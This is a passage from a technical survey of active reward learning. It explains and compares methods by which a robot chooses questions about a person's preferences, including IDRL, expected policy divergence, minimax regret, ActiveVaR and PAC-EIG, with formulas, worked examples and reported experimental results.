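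The robot shows the user its current path and an alternative. The two paths define a plane that divides the possible weights in two, and the user's choice picks a side. If the user is right with probability $p$, the robot multiplies the probability of each region on the chosen side by $p$, each region on the other side by $1-p$, and each region the plane passes through by one half. The robot chooses the alternative it expects to lower the sum of these products the most. A wrong answer makes the true region less probable but doesn't eliminate it, so later answers can correct the mistake.

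Wilde and colleagues compared this method with volume removal in 180 simulated trials of 30 questions each. The robot settled on the right region in 70% of trials, against 40% with volume removal. When simulated users gave the wrong answer 20% of the time, the figures fell to 42% and 20%. Equivalence regions differ greatly in size, so volume removal can rule out a large volume of weights while barely narrowing the choice of path. Volume removal is a weak baseline, though, because it is known to favour uninformative questions.

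In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (2020), Wilde, Kulić and Smith reported that their earlier method learns slowly in some problems because every available question changes the robot's belief about only a few regions. This happens when the planes pass through most of the regions, because multiplying the belief in each of those regions by one half gives no information about which is more likely. Equivalence regions also don't capture how much paths differ, so a path one second slower counts as just as wrong as one an hour slower. Wilde and colleagues therefore switched to choosing questions by regret, while others have used measures of similarity between rewards as a softer form of grouping.

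### Noise, continuous rewards and long lists

Under the Bradley-Terry model, any answer is possible whatever the true reward, so no answer eliminates a candidate or cuts an edge. Golovin and colleagues solve this by treating every possible complete record of answers as a separate hypothesis. They group the records by the best decision given all the answers in each. The learner stops when the remaining answers could no longer change its decision.

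This works in principle, but the number of possible records grows exponentially with the number of questions, and twenty yes-or-no questions already give more than a million. With eight candidates and a 10% error rate on each question, Golovin and colleagues' bound is about 97 times the minimum number of questions, so it gives no useful limit when there are only 20 to ask.

They also offer a fast approximation, EffECXtive, which uses only the probabilities of the classes. They tested it on finding out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between lotteries. With noisy simulated answers, EffECXtive did better than information gain, while binary search and value of information did worse than random questions. When the theories' parameters were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than EffECXtive. Because EffECXtive uses only class probabilities,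 it loses edge cutting's protection against missing useful combinations of questions, and it would fail on the example with 1,024 classes.

With continuous rewards, $p_{\min}$ approaches zero as the list of candidates grows, and the bound grows without limit. If the possible paths are also continuous, a tiny change in the weights can change the best path slightly. Regions based on exact optimality then shrink towards single points, and the learner must again identify the whole reward. Accepting any path with a small enough regret makes the regions larger, but it also makes them overlap more, which raises $k$. HEC's computation grows exponentially with $k$ in the worst case. In the film experiment, its running time rose from 0.026 seconds at $k=2$ to 2.5 seconds at $k=4$, and was at most close to two minutes at $k=5$. *Near-Optimal Edge Evaluation in Explicit Generalized Binomial Graphs* (2017)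 describes DiRECt, an alternative that needs less computation. It sets up a separate edge-cutting problem for each region and stops when it has solved any one of them.

Even listing the regions can take too much computation. Wilde and colleagues proved that counting the different best paths on a map is #P-hard, so no efficient method is known and probably none exists. Their robot instead samples weights at random and finds the best path for each, which can miss small regions. If the person's true weights lie in a missed region, the robot can assign high confidence to a path that isn't the best one, and its stopping rule will not reveal the error.

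## Asking about the difference between plausibly optimal policies

Decision regions work poorly when rewards and paths are continuous, and Lindner and colleagues don't use them. In their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), the learner finds a few policies that could be best and asks about the differences between their returns. It asks few questions about two policies with nearly equal returns, because there is little difference to learn about.

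### From sampled rewards to a question

Each round has four steps.

1. The learner samples a reward function from its posterior and computes a policy that is best, or nearly best, under it. It repeats this several times (five in most of the experiments) to get a set of candidate policies.
2. It picks the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question that it expects to be most informative about that difference.
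4. It updates the posterior with the answer and, if time allows, computes new candidates.

After the last question, the learner plans with the posterior's average reward.

The first step is a form of Thompson sampling, also known as posterior sampling. A policy that is best under 30% of the posterior has a 30% chance of turning up in each draw, and it tends to drop out of the set as answers make it less plausible. Steps 2 and 3 are

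$$\pi_1,\pi_2\in\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c} H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\mid\mathcal D\big)$$

$$q^*\in\arg\max_{q} I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,y\mid q,\mathcal D\big)$$

where $\Pi_c$ is the set of candidates and $\hat G(\pi)$ is the learner's belief about the return of $\pi$. This belief is uncertain only because the reward is, since the learner can work out which states a policy visits. The second formula concerns the difference alone. A question can reveal a great deal about both returns and still score zero, if its answer moves them up or down together.

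### Why the target is not the best policy itself

Lindner and colleagues considered maximizing information about which policy is best, which seems more direct. They rejected it partly because the learner would need a probability for every possible policy. One of their test grids has 100 squares and five actions, which allows $5^{100}$ deterministic policies, or nearly $10^{70}$.

They also objected that the identity of the best policy doesn't show how much return is at stake. Suppose a robot's path has two forks. At the first, the return from going left minus the return from going right has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01. At the second, this difference has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. Left and right are equally likely to be better at the first fork, so an exact answer about the difference there gives 1 bit of information about which policy is best. At the second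 fork, left is better with probability 0.84, so an exact answer gives only 0.63 bits. A learner that picks questions to identify the best policy therefore asks about the first fork, where choosing without asking loses only 0.004 of return on average. Going left at the second fork without asking loses about 0.42 on average. IDRL asks about the second fork, because the difference in return has a far larger variance there.

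This works because the beliefs are continuous. If the learner has a finite list of candidate rewards, entropy also ignores the size of the difference, so a gap of plus or minus 0.01 and a gap of plus or minus 10 both have 1 bit of entropy. For such a list, the variance of the difference would be a better measure than the entropy in the general formula. Lindner and colleagues didn't run into this problem because all their implementations use Gaussian beliefs, for which the two measures agree.

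### The Gaussian form

The main implementation represents the reward as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the rewards of any set of states are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the rewards of two states are correlated. Let $\Sigma$ be the current covariance matrix of the rewards, and let $v=f^{\pi_1}-f^{\pi_2}$ be the difference between the two policies' expected visits to each state. The difference in return is then $\langle v,r\rangle$, and its variance is $v^{\top}\Sigma v$. The entropy of a Gaussian rises with its variance and depends on nothing else, so the two steps become

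$$\pi_1,\pi_2\in\arg\max_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\mid\mathcal D\big]$$

$$q^*\in\arg\min_{q}\mathrm{Var}\big[\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2)\mid\mathcal D\cup\{(q,y)\}\big]$$

Suppose a question asks for a weighted sum of rewards, with weights $c$, and the answer has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. The variance that remains after the answer is

$$v^{\top}\Sigma v-\frac{(v^{\top}\Sigma c)^2}{c^{\top}\Sigma c+\sigma_n^2}$$

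This expression doesn't depend on the actual answer, so the learner can score every question exactly before it asks any of them. The numerator is the squared covariance between the answer and the difference in return, so a question is useless if that covariance is zero.

Lindner and colleagues approximate a preference between two states as a weighted sum, although it isn't one. For rewards between 0 and 1, they assume the person picks state $a$ over state $b$ with probability $(1+r(a)-r(b))/2$. Someone who values the two states at 0.8 and 0.6 would pick the better one 60% of the time.

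The Gaussian form also partly solves the problem of questions that are useful only in combination. In the earlier example with two yes-or-no answers, the general version of IDRL would score both questions at zero, just as one-step value of information does. But with Gaussian beliefs and linear answers, if no single answer is correlated with the difference, no combination of answers is informative about it either.

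### The four foods

In the food-gathering example, the robot's two candidate policies both collect the cherry and miss the pear. They differ only in whether they collect the apple or the corn. Suppose the robot's beliefs about the foods are independent, each with a mean of 5, and that the variances are 25 for the cherry, 16 for the pear, and 4 each for the apple and the corn. For simplicity, suppose also that there is no discounting and the person's ratings are exact.

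The cherry adds the same amount to both returns, so the difference between them is the apple's value minus the corn's. This difference has mean 0 and variance $4+4=8$. Rating the apple cuts the variance to 4, and then rating the corn cuts it to 0. A learner that maximizes information about the reward asks the question whose answer has the highest variance, so it starts with the cherry and the pear.

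| Questions asked | IDRL | Variance of the difference | Information about the reward | Variance of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 8 | | 8 |
| 1 | Apple | 4 | Cherry | 8 |
| 2 | Corn | 0 | Pear | 8 |
| 3 | | | Apple | 4 |
| 4 | | | Corn | 0 |

Suppose the person rates the apple at 6 and the corn at 4. After the first answer, the difference has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, so the apple route is better with probability 0.69. If the robot stopped there, its expected regret would be about 0.4. The second answer shows that the apple route is better by 2. After two questions, the other learner still has no reason to prefer either route.

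Questions about the cherry are useless here only because the beliefs are independent. Suppose the robot thinks that people who like cherries tend to like apples, with a covariance of 5 between the two values. A cherry rating would then lower the variance of the difference by $5^2/25=1$, from 8 to 7. The robot would still ask about the apple first, but it could learn something by asking about the cherry if the person had never tasted an apple.

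### Asking what would change the policy most

Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015), in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, had already chosen questions by their effect on the policy. Their robot attempts a movement, a person rates some of the attempts with a number, and the robot improves its policy and its reward model together. For each attempt that the person could rate, the learner imagines a rating, adds it to the reward model, and computes the policy that would follow. It compares this policy, $\pi_{q,y}$, with the policy $\tilde\pi$ that it would adopt without the rating. The score is the expected policy divergence (EPD):

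$$\mathrm{EPD}(q)=\mathbb E_{y}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{q,y}\,\|\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The learner asks for a rating only if the score exceeds a fixed threshold.

Daniel and colleagues compared EPD with probability of improvement, a standard criterion that favors attempts likely to beat the best one so far. On a simulated arm with five links, EPD reached about the same reward with fewer ratings. EPD stopped requesting ratings once the policy had settled, after around 400 attempts, while the other learner kept requesting them. On a simulated task of swinging a pendulum upright, EPD needed less than half as many ratings. A real robot learned the same task in all three trials with about eight ratings on average, although the researchers did the rating.

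EPD's weakness is that a large change in policy may be only a small improvement. One answer might send a robot down a completely different route for a gain of 0.01, while another might change a single move for a gain of 5. For deterministic policies, Lindner and colleagues measured the change by counting the states in which the two policies differ, which ranks the first answer higher. EPD did worse than IDRL in their grid experiments.

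That comparison put EPD at something of a disadvantage because, to save computation, Lindner and colleagues imagined only an optimistic answer to each question. Daniel and colleagues had tested this shortcut and found that it needed more ratings than imagining one high answer and one low one. Even with the shortcut, EPD must compute a new policy for every question it considers, whereas IDRL computes one for each candidate policy. Lindner and colleagues found that EPD required too much computation to run on their larger tasks.

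### What the simulations found

The grid experiments used 10-by-10 maps with random walls and twenty objects of ten types, and the robot had to find the most valuable object it could reach. After the same limited number of questions, IDRL had found better policies than the other methods, both with ratings and with comparisons. Two smaller tests help explain why. In one, the robot moves along a chain of 20 squares, but it always moves right in the first ten whatever action it takes, so questions about those squares are less useful. In the other, the robot chooses between two paths. Every square on the first is worth 0.8, while the second has the best square but a lower average, so a learner that looks for the highest reward concentrates on the wrong path.

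The driving task is a simulated highway with one other car, and the learner compares pairs of trajectories. IDRL again had the lowest regret, but its advantage over information gain about the reward was small.

The largest gains came in a corridor of 13 cells, where a simulated robot, either a "swimmer" or a four-legged "ant", has to move forward and stop at a goal. The learner asks for ratings of short clips. The table shows the regret after 20 ratings and, for IDRL, how often the learner recomputed its candidate policies over those ratings.

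| Method | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, 20 updates | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| IDRL, 4 updates | 2.8 | 5 |
| IDRL, 2 updates | 5.1 | 8 |
| IDRL, 1 update | 7.6 | 12 |

IDRL first asked about clips near the starting position, then about clips further along the corridor as the robot learned to walk or swim. The other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor. But Lindner and colleagues designed this task because the standard ones were too easy for their Gaussian model, and the design suits IDRL. The reward has 39 weights, three for each cell, so a rating from one cell gives little information about the others, and a badly placed question is almost entirely wasted.

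The last experiment covered eight standard tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with 1,400 comparisons of clips in each. A neural network represented the reward. The learner treated the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain and fit a Gaussian to them, so the variance formulas still applied. Averaged over the tasks, IDRL learned good policies faster than methods that chose questions at random or by information gain about the reward. It was clearly better on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and did about as well as the others on Walker2d. Random questions did better on a few tasks, including HalfCheetah, the only task on which Lindner and colleagues had tuned their settings.

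The mixed results may depend more on which questions were available than on how IDRL ranks them. IDRL could ask about clips of its candidate policies, which the other methods didn't have. When Lindner and colleagues removed those clips, IDRL's average score usually fell, but it rose on the Swimmer task. With only five runs per task, differences on individual tasks are hard to distinguish from chance.

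IDRL found better policies, but its reward model was not generally more accurate. On the driving and corridor tasks, its learned weights were not necessarily closer to the true weights than the other methods' were. In the small environments, its error averaged over all states was usually higher. We would expect this from the four-food example, in which the robot finds the right route without learning anything new about the cherry or the pear.

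A hidden reward function supplied every answer in these experiments, so they don't show how people would handle the questions. The Gaussian version treats every answer as equally noisy, so nothing in it favors easy questions over hard ones. Bıyık and colleagues' criterion does favor easier questions, and their participants noticed the difference.

### When the focus on policies pays

The advantage seems to depend on how much of the reward is irrelevant to the choice. The driving reward has only four features and a constant, so there is little to ignore. Bajgar and colleagues found a similar pattern with an expert who shows the right action in a chosen state. Their score measures information about the regret of the current policy, with each state weighted by how often the policy visits it. On a 10-by-10 grid with two possible starting squares, the learner using this score reached zero regret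 within 50 questions and clearly beat one using information gain about the reward. Without the weighting, it did no better than information gain. On an 8-by-8 grid where the agent could start anywhere, the two did equally well, presumably because almost every square mattered for some starting position.

A different analysis applies when the learner has a fixed set of recorded behaviour and can only choose which parts to have a person rate. Zhang, Chaudhari and da Silva (2026), in *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback*, call IDRL the closest earlier approach to their own. They prove that, with high probability,

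$$\text{regret}\le\Gamma+\frac{2\alpha}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\pi^*}\big[\sigma(s,a)^2\big]}$$

The term $\Gamma$ comes from the limits of the recorded data, which ratings cannot change. The other term averages the squared uncertainty about the reward, $\sigma^2$, over the states and actions of the truly best policy. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the width of the confidence interval. Because the best policy is unknown, the method searches for states with uncertain rewards from which the agent can reach the states that currently seem most valuable.

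The bound and IDRL differ on which foods matter. The best route passes the cherry, so the bound includes the uncertainty about it, even though the cherry can't affect the choice. If the apple route is best, the bound leaves out the corn, because the learner in Zhang and colleagues' analysis is pessimistic and values each uncertain reward near the bottom of its plausible range. Suppose it subtracts one standard deviation. Once it knows that the apple is worth 6, it values the corn at $5-2=3$ and takes the apple route without asking about the corn. That choice would be wrong if the corn were worth more than 6, but then the corn route would be best and the bound would include the corn.

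Ratings of states off the best path can also matter. Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025), in *Which Rewards Matter?*, looked for the sets of states whose ratings led to the best policies. The useful ratings either guided the agent along the best trajectories or helped it return to good behaviour after a mistake. IDRL accounts for such recoveries only to the extent that its candidate policies make mistakes in simulation.

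Later researchers have used parts of IDRL's approach without adopting its score as a standard. The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also samples a reward and computes the best policy for it, then learns from preferences. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) makes question selection practical for neural-network rewards, but it still chooses the question whose answer would give the most information about the network's parameters.

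### Computing time and missing candidates

IDRL saves questions by doing more computation. In the corridor tasks, it ran for about 40 hours when it updated its candidates after every question, compared with two or three hours for the other methods. Computing the candidates only once reduced this to about 20 hours for the swimmer and 10 for the ant, but the table shows how that affected regret. On the MuJoCo tasks, IDRL took about 80 hours on one graphics processor and the others about 20. A person can rate twenty short clips in a few minutes, so a day and a half of extra computing isn't worthwhile unless answers are much harder to get than that. IDRL also has to train a policy for every reward it samples, which takes too much practice for a physical robot without a good simulator.

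Another weakness is the small number of candidates. Lindner and colleagues argue that the method finds the best policy quickly if the candidate set contains it, but five samples can easily miss it. After the person rates the apple at 6, the corn route still has a 31% chance of being best. The probability that all five samples recommend the apple route is $0.69^5$, or about 16%, and then the candidates don't differ, so the learner has no question to ask. A policy with a 10% chance of being best is missing from a set of five 59% of the time. Drawing new samples every round gives such a policy more chances to appear, unless the learner stops first. More samples don't help if the planning algorithm can't find the best policy for the sampled reward.

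Old candidates cause the opposite problem. Suppose the person had rated the apple at 15 instead of 6. The apple route would then be better by 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and the chance that the corn route is best would be less than one in a million. The variance of the difference would still be 4, as it was after a rating of 6, so a learner that kept both candidates would ask about the corn. If it drew new candidates instead, they would almost certainly all take the apple route, and the question would be unnecessary. Old candidates may be one reason regret rose so much in the corridor when the learner updated them less often.

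The method has no proven limit on the number of questions it needs. If the set of states is finite and the candidates are fixed, however, the task is a special case of a bandit problem for which such limits exist. Lindner and colleagues designed IDRL for a single environment and acknowledge that the reward it learns might not generalize well. The four-food robot, for example, ends with only its initial guesses about the cherry and the pear. Lindner and colleagues suggest choosing questions for a distribution of environments instead. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes a step in this direction for demonstrations by choosing which of several environments to learn from next.

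## Asking where a wrong choice would cost most

IDRL finds the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain. Another group of methods finds the reward functions under which the learner's current choice would lose the most, and selects questions about those. The oldest uses only the worst case, without probabilities. Later ones weight each possible loss by its plausibility, or ignore the least likely few percent.

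### The smallest worst-case loss

*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) describes a learner that keeps a set of feasible reward functions, which are all those that fit the person's answers so far. The learner picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the feasible reward under which that policy falls furthest short of the best one. Suppose there are two feasible rewards and three policies.

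| Policy | Return under reward 1 | Return under reward 2 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Q | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| S | 7 | 7 | 3 |

If the learner picks P, the adversary picks reward 2, under which Q would have returned 10 more. If the learner picks S, the adversary can make it lose only 3. S therefore has the smallest maximum regret, although it isn't the best policy under either reward. Regan and Boutilier call the adversary's choice the witness reward, and the best policy under that reward the witness policy. The regret that remains when the learner chooses as well as it can is the minimax regret:

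$$\mathrm{MMR}(\mathcal R)=\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\max_{\pi'}\;\big[G_r(\pi')-G_r(\pi)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the feasible set and $G_r(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. Whichever feasible reward is true, no policy can beat the chosen one by more than this amount. In the example, one question removes the regret of 3. If the person prefers P to Q, reward 1 must be true and the learner switches to P; otherwise it switches to Q.

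Most earlier work on planning with uncertain models used maximin, which picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. Suppose there is also a reward 3, under which P and Q return 0 and S returns −1. Maximin now rejects S, because −1 is the lowest return in the table, and picks P or Q, either of which could fall 10 short of the best policy. Minimax regret still picks S, which falls only 1 short under reward 3 because no policy does well there.

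A program can find the minimax-regret policy by playing the game in turns. It starts with a short list of the adversary's possible replies and finds the policy that loses least against them. It then finds the adversary's best reply to that policy and adds it to the list. If the list starts with reward 1 and P, the learner picks P, and the adversary replies with reward 2 and Q. The learner then picks S against both replies, and the program stops because the adversary can't make S lose more than 3.

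Finding the adversary's best reply is the slow part. Regan and Boutilier could find it exactly only for small problems, so they also used an approximation whose average error in minimax regret was well under 10%. Planning several questions at once is harder still. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) proves that just computing the worst-case regret left by a given set of questions is NP-hard, even with only two items to recommend.

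### Asking about the current solution

Regan and Boutilier's learner has an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It asks yes-or-no questions such as "is this reward at least 5?", always with the threshold halfway between the bounds, so either answer halves the range. The person can answer through a standard gamble, without putting a number on the reward.

Their method for choosing which reward to ask about is the current solution strategy, which came from work on one-off decisions. Braziunas (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, for example, applies minimax regret to configuring products that have many attributes. In the sequential version, let $\pi$ be the minimax-regret policy, $\pi'$ the witness policy, and $\Delta(s,a)$ the gap between the bounds on one reward. The learner asks about the state and action with the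 highest value of

$$\max\{f^{\pi}(s,a),\,f^{\pi'}(s,a)\}\;\Delta(s,a)$$

where $f$ counts discounted visits, as before. A reward that neither policy collects scores zero, however uncertain it is.

Regan and Boutilier tested the current solution strategy on 20 random decision processes, each with ten states, five actions and therefore 50 unknown rewards. The learner reduced its maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, so its policy was provably optimal. But the total length of the reward ranges was still 67.8% of the original. A learner that always halved the widest range cut this total to 15.6%, but its regret fell more slowly. With the current solution strategy, the learner asked no questions about most rewards and up to eight about a few.

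The second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of state and action. The questions were answered by a server instead of a person, and it had to run a computationally demanding simulation to calculate its benefit from a given allocation. Regret fell to almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations. When the learner chose its policies by maximin instead, its questions covered 68%.

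The strategy still wastes some questions. Regret depends on the difference between the two policies' visits to a state, but the score uses the larger of the two. In the food world with $\gamma=0.9$, both routes pass the cherry (0.729 discounted visits), and each also passes either the apple or the corn (0.9). Suppose the cherry could be worth anything from 0 to 10, and the apple and the corn anything from 0 to 4. The cherry then scores 7.29 and the other foods at most 3.6. The learner asks about the cherry twice before it asks about the apple or the corn, even though the cherry's value cancels out of the regret. Weighting each range by the difference in visits would avoid this.

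A small minimax regret is not evidence that the learner has the reward right, because so much of the reward stays uncertain. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) makes this point about stakeholders' utilities, which are meant to be combined and reused as the available policies change. It notes that minimax regret can give accurate weights if the learner measures regret over every possible direction of the weights instead of over the feasible policies. If the true weights $u$ and the estimate $\hat u$ both have length 1, this regret is $1-u\cdot\hat u$, which equals half the squared distance between them. A maximum regret of $\varepsilon^2/2$ therefore puts the estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the truth. But the learner then has to identify the whole reward, so it no longer saves questions.

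### Showing the two paths that could be most wrong

Wilde and colleagues turned to maximum regret after their equivalence regions proved slow to learn. Their robot shows the user two paths, and each path is the best one under some plausible set of weights. They measure regret as a ratio of costs instead of a difference in returns. If path $P$ is best under weights $w^P$, its regret under other weights $w^Q$ is

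$$r(w^P,w^Q)=\frac{c(P,w^Q)}{c^*(w^Q)}$$

where $c(P,w^Q)$ is the cost of $P$ under $w^Q$ and $c^*(w^Q)$ is the lowest cost any path can have under those weights. A value of 1 means that $P$ would be just as good. The robot picks the pair with the highest symmetric regret, weighted by the posterior probabilities of the two sets of weights:

$$P(w^P)\,P(w^Q)\,\big[r(w^P,w^Q)+r(w^Q,w^P)\big]$$

For example, suppose that under $w^Q$ path $P$ costs 40 and path $Q$ costs 10, while under $w^P$ path $Q$ costs 15 and path $P$ costs 10. The two ratios are 4 and 1.5, so if the posterior probabilities are 0.6 and 0.3, the score is $0.6\times0.3\times5.5=0.99$. The score includes both directions because the robot doesn't know which path the user will reject, and either answer should rule out a high-cost mistake.

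Because the score uses ratios, a one-minute detour on a one-minute trip counts as much as an hour's detour on an hour's trip. Two identical paths also score 2 instead of 0, so once one set of weights is much more probable than the rest, the top-scoring question could show the same path twice. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would prevent this. The version Wilde and colleagues used for driving measures one minus the ratio, so it already gives identical paths a score of 0.

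One experiment used 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car on a three-lane road to show why learning the weights is the wrong goal. Each set had a weight error, based on the angle between those weights and the user's, and a path error, which is how much worse the resulting path is for the user than the best path. The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, but the path errors took only a few distinct values, even though the car could move continuously. Many different sets of weights must therefore lead to nearly the same driving.

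Wilde and colleagues then compared maximum regret with Bıyık and colleagues' information criterion in 200 simulated runs of ten questions per task. In the driving task, which has only four features, the information criterion learned the weights more accurately, but the two methods found about equally good paths. When the driving task included extra features such as acceleration, maximum regret brought the path error close to zero in three quarters of the runs by the eighth question. The information criterion improved little after the sixth, and a quarter of its runs ended with errors ranging up to about 0.2 or more. In the third task, a robot had to cross a site with 18 marked areas. The two methods learned the weights equally badly, but nearly all runs with maximum regret found the best path after five questions, while the information criterion still had an average error of about 0.15 after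 eight.

The first pair of columns in the table gives the average probability that a simulated user picks the path that is really better. The second pair gives the correlation between each kind of error in the training situation and the path error in new situations.

| Task | Correct answers, maximum regret | Correct answers, information | Path error as predictor | Weight error as predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
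| Driving | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
| Driving, more features | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Marked areas | 0.99 | 0.99 | none | none |

Maximum regret produces easy questions as a side effect, because it pairs paths whose costs are far apart. The correlations show that in the driving tasks, accurate weights carried over to new situations no better than a good path did, unless the weights were almost perfect. On the site with marked areas, where each weight matters only to routes that pass through one particular area, neither error predicted anything. Since calculating either error requires the true weights, *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) also reports the likelihood of the user's answers, which can be calculated without them but is a poor guide to how well the robot will behave.

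No real users took part, and real users might find these questions harder. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that one person can hold several conflicting priorities. A person may be unable to decide whether a runaway trolley should spare a thousand strangers or their own mother, even though the options differ enormously by either priority. Maximum regret may produce many such conflicts, because it selects paths that are best under very different weights. Flanigan and Si's simulations suggest that letting people report indecision can considerably reduce the number of questions needed.

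Maximum regret hasn't replaced information gain. *CRED* (2026), a method that designs new environments to ask about, lists maximum regret as an option but uses information gain about the weights.

### Asking for demonstrations where the risk is high

A learner can also ask a person to demonstrate the right action in a particular state. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) introduces ActiveVaR, a method that chooses these states by value at risk, a measure from finance. The 95% value at risk is the loss that the learner expects to exceed at most 5% of the time.

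1. Sample reward functions from the posterior, and plan a policy for the most probable one.
2. For each state, compute how much return this policy would lose from there under every sampled reward.
3. Sort the losses for each state and take the one at the 95th percentile.
4. Ask for a demonstration in the state where this number is highest, and stop once it is below a chosen limit in every state.

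Suppose the learner has drawn 100 rewards and is considering three states.

| State | Loss under the sampled rewards | Average | 95th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 under all of them | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 20 under ten, 0 under the rest | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 1,000 under three, 0 under the rest | 30 | 0 | 1,000 |

ActiveVaR asks about B, while a learner that used the average or worst loss would ask about C. ActiveVaR treats C as perfectly safe because the disaster has a probability of only 3% and the measure doesn't count losses beyond the percentile. This makes ActiveVaR less likely to ask about improbable losses, but it is a poor guide when such a loss would be disastrous.

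In one test, a simulated robot learned where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. One demonstration with the vase in the middle of the table could mean that it belongs in the middle, next to a cup, or anywhere. The robot considered 50 random arrangements of the other objects and asked about the one with the highest value at risk. It made smaller errors than a robot that asked about random arrangements, and its 95% bound stayed above its largest error. In a grid world where only some squares were informative, asking at random took 3.45 times as many demonstrations as asking by value at risk to make the worst loss negligible.

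Brown and colleagues also had the robot show its own behaviour and ask a person to mark the good and bad parts. With this kind of question, an older method based on information gain learned more per question than ActiveVaR, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, while ActiveVaR took a hundredth of a second.

The stopping rule is easy to interpret. If the limit is a percentage of the best possible return, a designer can tell the robot to stop asking when it is 95% sure of being within 5% of the best. This confidence comes from the robot's own posterior, so it is only as reliable as the prior and the model of the demonstrator.

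### Three labels for each action

Bajgar and colleagues aim for a similar standard, called probably approximately correct, or PAC. A policy meets it if its regret is below a tolerance $\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ under the posterior. Ideally, the learner would ask for the demonstration expected to reduce regret the most, but to find it, the learner would have to update its posterior and plan again for every demonstration the person might give. Bajgar and colleagues judge this far too slow and use information gain instead.

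Their score, PAC-EIG, is the expected information gain about whether the current policy's actions are good enough. The learner compares the policy's action in each state with every alternative, assuming it acts optimally afterwards, and uses three labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Correct | The alternative is no better |
| Approximately correct | The alternative is better by less than $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ |
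| Not correct | The alternative is better by at least $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ |

The factor $1-\gamma$ accounts for small losses adding up, since a loss of $(1-\gamma)\epsilon$ at every step totals $\epsilon$ after discounting. The true labels are unknown, so the learner requests the demonstration expected to reveal the most about them. Reward-EIG, the companion score, measures information about the reward, so it can still give a high score to questions about a difference whose label is already certain.

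Bajgar and colleagues prove that PAC-EIG eventually produces a policy that meets the standard, which they describe as the first such guarantee for imperfect demonstrators. If no policy meets the standard yet, there must be a state where the current action has a real chance of being "not correct". The person would tend to act differently there depending on whether the action is correct, so a demonstration must provide at least some minimum amount of information. The total uncertainty about the labels is finite, so the learner can't go on forever without meeting the standard. The expected number of demonstrations is at most

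$$\frac{4\,h_{\max}\,|\mathcal A|^2(|\mathcal A|-1)^3|\mathcal S|}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\epsilon}\big)^2}$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $h_{\max}$ is the largest possible entropy of the labels. For a grid of 100 squares with five actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=\delta=0.1$, this limit is about nine trillion. In the experiment with these settings, the learner met the standard within 50 demonstrations. The theorem is useful because it shows that the learner can't get stuck, and Bajgar and colleagues don't claim that the limit is tight.

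That learner used the score weighted by the policy's visits, but the proof covers the unweighted version, which did no better there than ActiveVaR. ActiveVaR also did about as well as Bajgar and colleagues' scores on the smaller grid, where the agent could start anywhere. The labels ignore the size of a mistake once it passes the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, an action that may lose 0.02 in value and one that may lose 5 both count as "not correct", so the learner has no reason to ask about the second one first.

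### How earlier scores go wrong

Bajgar and colleagues built small examples in which older scores lead the learner to choose bad questions. A 2023 method by Kweon and colleagues fails most seriously. It looks for demonstrations that pass through states where the person's action is hard to predict. On a grid with a jail square that the agent can never leave, all actions in the jail are equally good, so the person picks among them at random and the learner can never predict the choice. Since the jail always has the highest score, the learner asks for demonstrations there forever and learns nothing. In 16 simulated runs on such a grid, PAC-EIG and Reward-EIG both found the best policy within ten demonstrations every time.

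A 2009 method by Lopes and colleagues measures uncertainty about how often the person would choose each action. Suppose that in one state the left action is equally likely to be worth 5 or 7, and the right action is worth 1. Left is better either way, but the person would choose it slightly more often if it were worth 7, so the probability of choosing left is uncertain and the state scores 1 bit. In another state, each action is independently worth 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 otherwise. That state scores only 0.86 bits, although either action could be better there. The learner therefore queries the first state, where no answer can change its choice.

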